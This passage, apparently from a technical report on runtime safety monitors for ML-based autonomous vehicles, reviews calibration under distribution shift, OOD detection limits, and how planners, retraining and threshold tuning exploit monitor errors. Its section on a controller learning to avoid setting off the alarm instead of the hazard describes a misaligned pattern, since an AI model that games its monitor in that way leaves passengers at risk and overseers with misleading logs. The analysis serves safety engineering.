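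Extra false alarms don't make up for the misses. If the weakened monitor also raised an alarm in 30% of the moments when perception was adequate, it would be silent less often, but the chance that perception was inadequate while it was silent would rise from 22% to 28%.

A rare condition can produce most of the failures that a monitor misses. Suppose that fog covers only 1% of the shuttle's driving and weakens the monitor. Fog then accounts for about 62% of the moments of inadequate perception that the monitor misses, even though the chance that perception is inadequate while the monitor is silent, averaged over the year, is only about 0.3%.

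Besides weather, Hodge and colleagues list faults in the system itself as possible causes, such as a camera that starts producing blurred images, a worn mounting that adds vibration, or a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. Another cause is sampling bias, which arises because some data are too expensive or dangerous to collect. This is a particular problem for monitors, since engineers need recorded failures to measure how many the monitor catches.

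### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a very common type of network becomes more confident as its inputs become less like its training data.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Which units receive a positive input depends on the image, and this divides all possible images into a finite number of regions. Within a region, the same units are active, so each class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

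Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing factor α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, α*x* eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each class score changes in a straight line as α grows, and the gap between the leading class and every other class widens without limit. The softmax turns that gap into a confidence. With two classes,

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

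If the gap is 0.2 × α, the confidence is 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. In general, for almost every *x* and every ε > 0, there are a factor α and a class *k* for which

exp(f_k(αx)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(αx)) ≥ 1 − ε,

where *f_r* is the score of class *r*. The theorem assumes that no region gives two classes identical weights, because the gap between those classes would then stop growing. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

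*Temperature scaling*, a popular way to calibrate a classifier, divides every score by a constant *T*, which engineers fit on held-out data. This does not remove the problem. With *T* = 2, the network in the example still reaches the same confidence, but at twice the distance. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not help either, because the confidence on these inputs is high.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, whereas the pixel values of an image have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested whether networks are also overconfident within that range. They multiplied each image of random noise by a factor large enough to bring the network's confidence to 99.9%. For four networks trained on different image collections, the median factor was between 1.5 and 28. They then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, and for every network at least 98% of the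 noise images still received more than 95% confidence.

A shuttle's camera will rarely record amplified noise, so a test with real photographs is more relevant. One network trained to recognize ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on test pictures from those classes and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of them. A monitor with a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of the animal and vehicle pictures would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

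Hein and colleagues retrained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes whenever it received noise. The share of house numbers accepted fell to 12%, and the error rate on familiar pictures did not rise. But for photographs of other everyday objects in the same style as the training pictures, the share fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%. The training helped with images that look quite different from the familiar ones, but an unfamiliar object on an ordinary street does not look that different.

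### Blind spots shared with the monitored component

Hein and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads only the classifier's output cannot recognise these inputs, because nothing in the output distinguishes them from easy ones. A monitor can also fail this way when it depends on the same sensor or internal features as the component it monitors.

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands beyond the last street lamp and leaves almost no trace in the shuttle's camera image. The network does not detect the pedestrian. An OOD detector that checks the same image may not flag it either, because it resembles an ordinary empty road at night, which may well be familiar from the detector's reference data. Better software cannot fix this, because the information is missing from the image.

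This alone could explain why the monitor does worse in fog. Let *s* be the share of inadequate moments that leave no trace in the image. Suppose the monitor catches every inadequate moment that does leave a trace, and raises an alarm on the rest only at its false-alarm rate of 5%. It then catches 1 − 0.95*s* of all inadequate moments. If *s* is 5%, it catches 95%, as it does on dry days. If fog hides enough pedestrians to raise *s* to 42%, it catches 60%.

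Sharing internal features can have a similar effect. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of Monte Carlo dropout. One switched off random units throughout the network, while the other, which needs less computing, did so only just before the last layer. On small photographs with added blur, noise and other damage, the median expected calibration error was 0.034 for the full version, 0.136 for the last-layer version and 0.127 for the plain network without dropout. The last-layer version probably did worse than the full version because the early layers turn a damaged image into features that resemble those of a clear image, and variation in the last layer cannot reveal an error made before it.

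A monitor can also inherit errors from the list of objects it receives. Lin and colleagues built one that predicts collisions from the positions of a car and its obstacles. To separate monitoring from object detection, they assume that its information about the map, the car's state and the obstacles is free of error. If the shuttle's engineers supplied such a monitor with the camera network's detections, its collision forecast would also omit any pedestrian the network missed.

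A monitor can be effective even when it shares a camera with the system it checks. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* describes a simulated taxiing aircraft whose monitor and perception network use the same camera images. The monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then tries to reconstruct it. A larger reconstruction error indicates that the image is less like the clear morning scenes on which both networks were trained. Rain, snow and darkness visibly change the images, and in the tests this monitor missed few faults and raised almost no false alarms.

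A separate source of information removes the shared blind spot but may have blind spots of its own. The runway ODD monitor that reads the aircraft's position does not depend on the camera, so it could not detect the blur. On the shuttle, a laser might detect the pedestrian in the dark coat. But thick fog weakens laser returns as well as camera images, so engineers cannot multiply the two sensors' failure rates to get the chance that both fail.

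### How far a proven miss rate can move

Conformal calibration limits the share of faults that a monitor misses, provided that new faults come from the same source as the calibration faults. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* contains a lemma that states what remains of the limit when the source changes. For each run of the aircraft,

P(no alarm up to the first fault | a fault occurs) ≤ δ + 1 / (|A| + 1) + TV(P, P′).

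A fault is a perception error outside a stated tolerance. For the taxiing aircraft, the tolerance was 7 degrees of heading and 1.3 metres of sideways position. The engineers choose δ, the miss rate they can accept. |*A*| is the number of calibration runs in which a fault occurred. *P* is the joint distribution of true state, estimated state and monitor score at the first fault in each of those runs. *P*′ is the same distribution for runs in service, counting only those in which no alarm came before the first fault.

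TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. TV appears in the formula because a missed fault is one such event. If the probability of a miss is at most 5% under *P*, it is at most 5% plus TV under *P*′.

With 99 calibration faults and δ = 4%, the first two terms add up to 5%. At a distance of 0.2, the limit becomes 25%. The true miss rate could still be 5% or lower, but the calibration no longer rules out a rate as high as 25%.

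An ordinary change in conditions can bring the miss rate close to the 25% limit. Suppose that none of the calibration faults happened in fog, that 20% of the faults in service do, and that the rest are like the calibration faults. If the fog faults look nothing like the others, the distance is 0.2. A monitor that misses all the fog faults and 5% of the rest has a miss rate of 0.2 + 0.8 × 5% = 24%.

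The lemma requires the calibration runs to be independent and come from a single distribution. Each run contributes only its first fault, which avoids the problem of thousands of nearly identical frames. The distance is guaranteed to be zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the engineers ran the calibration with the controller they will use in service, triggering the fallback at every true fault. A new controller can therefore loosen the limit even in the same weather, because it brings the aircraft into different situations.

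The distance is usually unknown and, according to the paper, cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions. To estimate it from data, engineers would need a sample of faults from the new conditions, and if the sample were large enough, they could recalibrate the monitor instead.

The limit also doesn't indicate how common faults are. If perception in fog were inadequate 40% of the time and the shuttle's monitor missed 25% of those moments, perception would be inadequate about 15% of the time that the monitor was silent.

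The taxiing simulations show how well the method works when the distance between calibration and test conditions is zero. The perception network was trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. The 100 calibration runs and the 900 test runs drew on the same mix of weather and times of day, and visibility often worsened during a run. The measured miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5%. The monitor stayed within its calibrated range even when the network was outside its training conditions, because the calibration runs included the bad weather.

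### What an OOD detector can learn

Since the shuttle cannot measure this distance while driving, its engineers might add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to flag when conditions leave the calibrated range. But there are theoretical limits to how well such a detector can work.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, analyse the problem using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. Under PAC, a problem is learnable if some method, given enough data, will very probably come close to the best available solution. OOD detection is difficult because the new inputs are diverse, unavailable in advance, and may belong to classes that were unknown during training. Fang and colleagues derive a condition that every learnable case must satisfy and use it to prove that OOD detection is not learnable in several scenarios.

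Suppose that 1% of the shuttle's reference images show a wet, shiny road. In one town, all the OOD images the shuttle will record show ice that looks exactly like a wet road. If ice is common enough there, the best detector flags shiny roads. In another town, no OOD image looks like a wet road, so the best detector accepts shiny roads. The reference images are the same for both towns because they contain no OOD images, so the engineers cannot tell from them which detector to build.

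The example assumes that OOD images can look the same as familiar ones and that one method has to work for every town. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice. If the engineers can list the changes that matter, such as fog, rain and a dirty lens, and collect examples of each, detecting those changes is much easier than detecting anything unfamiliar.

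Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one amount of data is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, in which the amount needed may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. This improves the theory but gives limited help to an assessor, who must decide whether a particular dataset is large enough without knowing which case the shuttle will meet.

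### Measurements of calibration under shift

Researchers have measured how much calibration worsens under distribution shift, mostly in image classifiers that output a label with a confidence score. The shuttle's monitor has a different task, so the measured values do not apply to it directly, but the studies do show which methods stay better calibrated.

Ovadia and colleagues made the early large comparison. They used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and ImageNet with a thousand, and applied 16 kinds of damage at five strengths to each. That gave 80 altered versions of each test set. The expected calibration errors were:

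| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the altered versions exceeded. Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged and mildly damaged images, but its error grew quickly as the damage increased. The *ensemble*, which averages the answers of networks trained separately from different random starting points, was the most robust. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

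These results did not hold for every kind of data. On online ad-click data with some entries randomly replaced, temperature scaling had a higher median error than the plain network (0.113 compared with 0.097), and the ensemble did no better than the plain network. Ovadia and colleagues also tested DNA sequences, mixing ten known classes of bacteria with sixty unknown ones. Even the best method was right in fewer than 65% of the cases where its confidence was at least 90%.

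Some newer networks have a different weakness, which is too little confidence on ordinary test images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three recent designs when it compared them with three older ones on ImageNet and on 97 altered or newly collected versions of it. On the ordinary images, one recent design, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094, while an older design was less accurate but had an error of only 0.038. On a newly collected test set, the recent networks' error fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older ones' rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

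The recent networks became better calibrated under shift because they had started with too little confidence, and shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. Recalibrating them on ordinary images removes the underconfidence that offset this effect. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, but for another recent network, EVA, it raised the error under the two strongest levels of damage by 0.018 and 0.034. An engineer who only minimises calibration error within the range may therefore make the monitor more dangerous outside it. Hekler and colleagues also warn that results from ImageNet transferred poorly to four sets of medical images, where older and newer convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, the other main family of designs.

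Artificial damage may be a poor substitute for real changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides prepared with a different stain. Networks that started from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, were consistently better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. Ensembles of three networks improved calibration further, and ensembles of networks that started from foundation models gave the best results. Methods designed for shift were not reliably better than simpler ones.

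Roschewitz and colleagues also improved the calibration of single networks under shift by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data. The added photographs amounted to about 10% of the original set. They helped even with medical images that look nothing like the textures, but they often made calibration worse on ordinary data. In ensembles, they often made calibration worse under shift as well. For ensembles, the researchers recommend calibrating each network on ordinary data and then averaging.

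Engineers now have better networks to start from than in 2019, but calibrating on clean data alone still fails under strong distribution shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of foundation models for satellite images. For one model, the calibration error under cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 afterwards, because the scaling had used only clear images. Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors.

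*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a new training method that had a lower calibration error than most of its competitors at every level of damage on CIFAR images. But Roschewitz and colleagues have shown that success on damaged copies of familiar photographs does not guarantee an advantage under real-world changes.

The largest improvement in *Beyond Accuracy* came from replacing the last stage of the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is typically less certain about inputs farther from its reference points. This roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. Similarly, Hein and colleagues had proved that networks that score an input by its closeness to training examples spread their confidence almost evenly over the classes when the input is far from all the examples. But when Ovadia and colleagues tried a Gaussian process as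 the last stage on CIFAR-10, it did no better than the other last-layer methods, so the shuttle's engineers would have to test it on their own camera images in fog.

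## How planners, retraining and threshold tuning exploit the monitor's errors

Choosing by the monitor's score, or by the number of alarms, can steer the shuttle towards situations where the monitor is wrong, even in dry daylight with the same camera and monitor. This is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. In fog, the monitor was wrong more often, but nothing steered the shuttle towards those errors.

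### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise.

Suppose the shuttle's planner compares paths that are all equally safe. The monitor scores each path with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The winner's score is then too high by the following amounts, in standard deviations of the error:

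| Paths compared | Average excess in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

If engineers calibrated the monitor on paths that nobody had selected, it will be overconfident about the selected ones.

The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their original simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that with three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Shared errors also weaken the effect, because an error that raises every score equally does not change which option scores highest. If half the error variance is common to all the paths, the excess for 100 paths falls from 2.5 to about 1.8.

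Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It pulls each score back towards the average, and pulls harder if the score is less reliable. If the true safety of the paths varies with standard deviation τ and the error has standard deviation σ, then, measuring scores from the average,

corrected score = score × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If σ is the same for every path, the ranking stays the same.

### Paths outside the calibrated range

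The monitor's error usually varies from path to path. Suppose 90 of 100 equally safe paths lie inside the calibrated range, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other ten lie outside it, where the standard deviation is 1.0.

The best of the 90 familiar paths typically scores about 0.25 too high. Each outside path has about a 60% chance of scoring lower, so the chance that all ten do is about 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. The planner therefore picks an outside path more than 99% of the time, and the winning score is about 1.5 too high. Even if only one path lay outside the range, the planner would pick it about 40% of the time.

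Since all these paths are equally safe, the choice does no harm. But if the paths outside the range were less safe by one unit, which is ten times the typical error inside the range, the planner would still pick one of them about two times in three. The planner chose the path for its high monitor score, so that score is no longer an independent check on the path, and the alarm will probably stay silent.

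The Bayesian correction would solve this problem if the engineers knew both error sizes. If the true safety of the paths varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correction multiplies scores for paths inside the calibrated range by 0.96 and scores for paths outside it by 0.2. An outside score of 1.5 then shrinks to 0.3, and the planner almost always stays inside the range. But the calibration data contain no outside paths, so the engineers have not measured the error of 1.0 there. If they assume an error of 0.1 everywhere, the correction multiplies every score by 0.96 and the ranking does not change.

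### Planners that search a learned model

Researchers have seen this happen with robots that plan using a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of a sequence of actions. The planner tries many sequences in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. A small average prediction error gives limited reassurance because, as *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains, the planner concentrates on sequences that the error makes look better than they are, and these may be rare in the data.

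Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect for a popular planner, the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran it on 148 problems in a simulated task, steering an agent through a door in a wall, and carried out the current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The planner found a working plan at some round for 122 of the problems, but its plan after round 30 failed on 64 of those.

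They also compared the predicted and true costs of competing candidates. At round 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost was real. By round 20 this had dropped to 44%, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

On this task the errors came from faulty training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the model predicted that each action would move the agent half as far as it really did. The planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plan succeeded 82% of the time.

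Not every planner has this problem. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that all the planners tested predicted better results than they achieved, but the gap was nearly the same for all of them. The paper found no evidence that its main planner, which uses the model's gradients, exploited the model more than random sampling did. Both papers measured progress towards a goal, but a planner that maximises a learned safety score faces the same problem.

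### Learned safety filters

A *safety filter* combines a monitor with a fallback. The monitor scores the safety of each action that the robot's controller proposes. If the score is too low, the fallback substitutes the action that the same monitor scores highest.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied filters that rely on a world model. In one example, a simulated car had to avoid a region that it never entered in the training data. The world model predicted that a car driving into the region would reappear somewhere safe, so a filter trained on these predictions would treat entering the region as safe.

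Their remedy is an *uncertainty penalty*. They train several networks to predict the next state and count strong disagreement between them as a failure, even if the predicted state looks safe. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Did not finish | Actions overridden |
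|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Learned filter with uncertainty penalty | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The penalty cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but the filter overrode the controller five times as often.

Several networks can also make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put a slippery patch in the path of a simulated car, and the patch made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions kept agreeing until the car hit an obstacle. Nobody had selected the patch by its score, so this is ordinary distribution shift, but a planner could exploit any error that all the networks share. In a simulated robot-arm task, the penalty instead made the filter too cautious. The filter often treated the arm's state as unfamiliar and kept intervening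 until the arm stalled.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the sensors then record. When recent errors grow, their filter considers a wider set of states around the next predicted state and uses the lowest safety value among them. They tested this in 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing filter. But the method reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, and it gives no formal guarantee of safety. Its calibration also assumes that runs in service resemble the calibration runs, an assumption that the filter's own recovery actions can violate.

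A filter may also lack the information it needs to tell safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe and an unsafe state can look identical once the world model has compressed the camera images, so the filter has to treat them alike. Of the three designs it compares, the one with a separate image encoder, trained only on safety labels, blocked the fewest safe actions.

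### Keeping the planner near the data

The most obvious remedy is to forbid actions outside the range of the training data. When Tian and colleagues tried this on the task with the wall, the planner lost 37% of the solved problems, down from 52%. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%. Only 3% of the planned actions there had been out of range. The planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

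An OOD detector that checks the predicted outcome does little better than guessing, because the planner has already searched for an outcome that looks like success. Given one failed and one successful plan, the best detector that Tian and colleagues tried on the predictions identified the failed one 56% of the time on the wall task and 63% on the cube task, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tian and colleagues propose a different check. A small network takes two successive predicted states and computes the total action needed to move between them. The planner then penalises any plan whose actions do not add up to that total. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76%, compared with 61% for an uncertainty penalty based on five networks. It increased planning time by at most 3.1%. The check brought no significant gain for planners that had failed on few problems, and on one maze task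 success fell from 100% to 92%.

*Skill-JEPA* (2026) keeps the planner's first candidates close to the training data and proves a limit on the model's average error for them. The limit no longer applies directly once the planner refines its search, which is when selection is strongest. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead extends the training data to where the planner goes, by repeatedly retraining the world model on the paths the planner produces. Each retrained model will have new errors, though, so engineers need to check the planner again after retraining.

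### One score for the alarm and the planner

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single learned score both to raise the alarm and to guide the planner. The score estimates how close a robot arm's controller is to completing its task. When the score shows that the controller has stopped making progress, a planner takes over briefly and searches a world model for actions that improve the same score. To limit the exploitation of model errors, the planner starts from the controller's own proposed action and varies it only in ways common in the recorded data. Crosby and colleagues say this reduces the exploitation but does not eliminate it.

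Each of 3,000 simulated trials ran twice from identical starting conditions, once with the monitor and planner and once without. Adding them raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. The alarm went off in 94% of the trials that would have failed and in 16% of those that would have succeeded. The interventions rescued 369 failing trials and spoiled 102 successful ones. On the one task that got worse, the world model sometimes predicted that the arm had grasped a thin wine bottle when it had not, and the arm tipped the bottle over.

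A score can be good enough for an alarm and still be a poor guide for a planner. Crosby and colleagues replaced their planner's score with another learned estimate of progress and left everything else the same. On four of the tasks, the success rate fell from 80.9% to 67.8%, barely above the 65.2% the controller achieved alone. With the substitute score, the planner succeeded in 152 trials that the controller alone had failed, but failed in 120 where the controller alone had succeeded. Crosby and colleagues suggest that a score of this kind can still detect failures well, which is one reason the calibrated range has to include how the score is used.

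The same distinction appeared on a real robot arm that had to open a lunchbox. With the monitor, the arm's success rate rose from 40% to 60%. No alarm went off in 16 of the 50 monitored trials, and all 16 succeeded. The alarm went off in the other 34, and 20 of these still failed. The monitor had detected every failure, so better detection would not have prevented these 20.

### When the monitored component improves

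Retraining can also weaken a monitor, even if nobody uses its score to choose an action. Let *detection coverage* be the share of hazardous situations that the monitor catches and averts. It is tempting to measure this once and reuse it for every later version of the controller:

accidents per km = hazardous situations per km × (1 − detection coverage).

Measuring the two factors separately takes much less testing than measuring the accident rate directly. But the coverage depends on which hazards the controller gets into, and training changes those.

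In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and they saved five versions of the network at successive stages of training. The monitor contained no machine learning. It tracked objects ahead with a laser scanner, which the network did not use, and braked if the car came too close to an object for its speed.

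Every controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, built from 150 trips through a simulated town, each with a different starting point. Each trip had four levels of difficulty: the default 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, twice the pedestrians, twice the vehicles, and twice both. Each level had four random variations.

Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same trip with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This pairing matters because an early false alarm could slow the car so that it never met the hazard, and nobody could then tell whether the monitor would have caught it. At the default difficulty, the results were:

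| Controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Detection coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

From controller 2 to controller 5, crashes without the monitor fell by 42%, but the vehicle with the monitor became no safer because training had removed only the kinds of crash that the monitor would have prevented anyway. Multiplying out the table shows that the monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per km with controller 2 and 0.17 with controller 5, and failed to prevent 0.12 per km with each.

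With twice as many vehicles, controller 5 crashed 26% less often than controller 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Averaged over the four difficulties, the complete vehicle's accident rate rose from 0.154 per km with controller 2 to 0.174 with controller 5. An assessor who reused the coverage measured with controller 2 would have predicted 0.107 for controller 5, 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect exists, not evidence of how often it occurs. Their cars were far less safe than any real product, which let them count many crashes. They also left out accidents that the monitor might cause, such as a rear-end collision after sudden braking. At every stage of training, the vehicle was safer with the monitor than without it. They rule out safety arguments that assume coverage will not drop as the controller improves, so engineers have to measure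 it again after each change.

A developer might select controllers by how few alarms they set off, although Terrosi and colleagues did not. If two new versions of the shuttle's camera network fail equally often and cause equally many false alarms, the version whose failures the monitor misses more often will set off fewer alarms. A developer who prefers fewer alarms will therefore choose that version.

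Training the controller on the monitor's signal could make this worse, because the controller may learn to avoid setting off the alarm rather than to avoid the hazard.

### Raising the threshold to cut nuisance alarms

With controller 5 at the default difficulty, the monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation raised a false alarm in 0.6% of frames. At ten frames a second, that is about one every 17 seconds. Passengers would not tolerate a shuttle that braked so often, and its engineers would soon come under pressure to raise the threshold.

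Suppose the shuttle monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for adequate and one for inadequate moments. The calibrated threshold gives 5% false alarms and catches 95% of the inadequate moments. Raising it has these effects per 10,000 moments, of which 200 are inadequate:

| False-alarm rate | Inadequate moments caught | Alarms | Inadequate moments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 680 | 10 |
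| 1% | 83% | 264 | 34 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 126 | 84 |

If the engineers measure both kinds of error again, this is an ordinary trade-off, which they can accept or reject. The danger is that they will judge the new threshold only by the alarms it raises.

They may also misjudge which alarms are a nuisance. At the original threshold, 190 of the 680 alarms were correct. If somebody is in the shuttle's way in only one in a hundred inadequate moments, about two of the 680 alarms coincide with a danger that a passenger would recognise. An operator who counts the rest as nuisance alarms mislabels 188 correct ones.

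Careful engineers might raise the threshold only as far as they can without missing any recorded fault. With 20 recorded faults, this puts the threshold at the lowest of the 20 scores. By the ranking argument behind conformal calibration, the chance of missing the next fault is 1 in 21, or about 5%, even though the record contains no misses. There is also a 5% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 14%. The miss rate may be higher still if the records come from investigations of earlier alarms, because they leave out the faults that the monitor had already missed.

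Seo and colleagues loosened the threshold on the disagreement between networks by 0.3 for the simulated car with the unseen region. The filter then accepted 98% of the safe states, up from 93%, but recognised only 43% of the unsafe ones, down from 95%. They had set the original threshold using only familiar driving because the training data contained no failures. An engineer with the same data would therefore have seen the improvement on safe states but not the loss on unsafe ones.

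Cutting nuisance alarms can still be worthwhile. Crosby and colleagues start each trial with a very high threshold and lower it over the first few seconds, because their score looks bad at the start even in successful trials. With a fixed low threshold, the success rate fell from 82.3% to 73.8%. Their schedule almost prevents alarms at the start, but they measured its effect on complete trials, with starting conditions like those in service.

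### How each case appears in the data

Each of these kinds of selection can make the alarm log look better, so engineers have to check the log against outcomes established from another source.

When a planner exploits the score, the actions it chooses turn out worse than their scores indicate, even if the scores are right on average across all the candidates. The gap tends to widen as the planner compares more options or searches for longer. In the example with 100 paths, outside paths make up 10% of the candidates but more than 99% of the paths the planner chooses. If the gap is the same size for every planner, as in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, that suggests the score is biased for some other reason.

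If prevented crashes fall faster than actual crashes after retraining, that is a sign that the controller is exploiting the monitor's errors. Between controllers 2 and 5, prevented crashes fell from 0.38 to 0.17 per km, while actual crashes stayed at about 0.12. The drop in prevented crashes might look like progress, but the share of hazardous situations that ended in a crash despite the monitor rose from 24% to 43%.

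When the threshold is raised, alarms drop suddenly on the day of the change, even though the camera network and the weather stay the same. Inadequate moments remain as common as before, but fewer of them set off an alarm. In the shuttle example, alarms fall from 680 to 264 per 10,000 moments, while missed failures rise from 10 to 34. The alarm log shows only the drop in alarms, so finding the extra misses requires reviewing moments when the monitor raised no alarm.

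## Testing a monitor outside its range before release

Before release, engineers should look for failures that the monitor misses, using cases where they know the truth. More data from inside the calibrated range would only repeat the calibration, so the shuttle's engineers need to test the monitor outside that range, running exactly as it will in service.

### Listing the departures

Engineers can start with the written range, because every item in it can change. For the shuttle, the obvious changes in weather and light are light rain, which its ODD permits, and then fog and darkness. Engineers can also test a blurred lens and a loose camera mounting, based on the system faults that Hodge and colleagues describe. The next version of the camera network and a planner that compares paths by their scores are also departures from the range. Altered images cannot represent these last two changes,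 so the engineers have to run the new network or the planner and record what happens.

Each change in weather or light needs to be tested at several levels of severity, preferably in physical units, such as fog with a visibility of 200, 100 and 50 metres. The mild levels matter because a monitor may detect thick fog easily but miss the thin fog that already hides a pedestrian.

Any list of test conditions will have gaps. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) examines a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. One training set consisted of ordinary runs down the runway, so it included no aircraft entering the runway halfway along, a gap that a list of weather conditions would not have revealed.

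Their analysis tool can use simulation to search for weak spots. It fits a statistical model of where the system is safe, then picks the next test near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. This saves time when each simulated run takes about three minutes. But like any search for counterexamples, it cannot show how often the monitor will fail in service.

### Holding out whole conditions

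Developers often keep a random fifth of their data for testing. This is a weak test for camera recordings because one foggy morning gives the shuttle thousands of nearly identical frames, and a random split puts some in the training data and their neighbours in the test data. Dario and colleagues avoided this by splitting their images by runway, with 22 runways for training, 5 for validation and 79 others for testing. The shuttle's engineers should likewise keep all frames from a drive in the same set.

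That is enough for a test inside the range. For a test outside it, they have to hold out a whole condition. If the condition is fog, it must be absent from both the data that train the monitor and the data that set its threshold, and appear only in the test. They can then repeat the test with rain held out, and again with dirty lenses. The results show how well the monitor works in conditions that were absent from its data, which is probably the best available guide to how well it will work in conditions that nobody has recorded.

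If the engineers adjust the monitor after seeing the fog results, fog is no longer a held-out condition, because retesting on the same recordings selects for a good score on them. At least one condition should stay unused until the final test.

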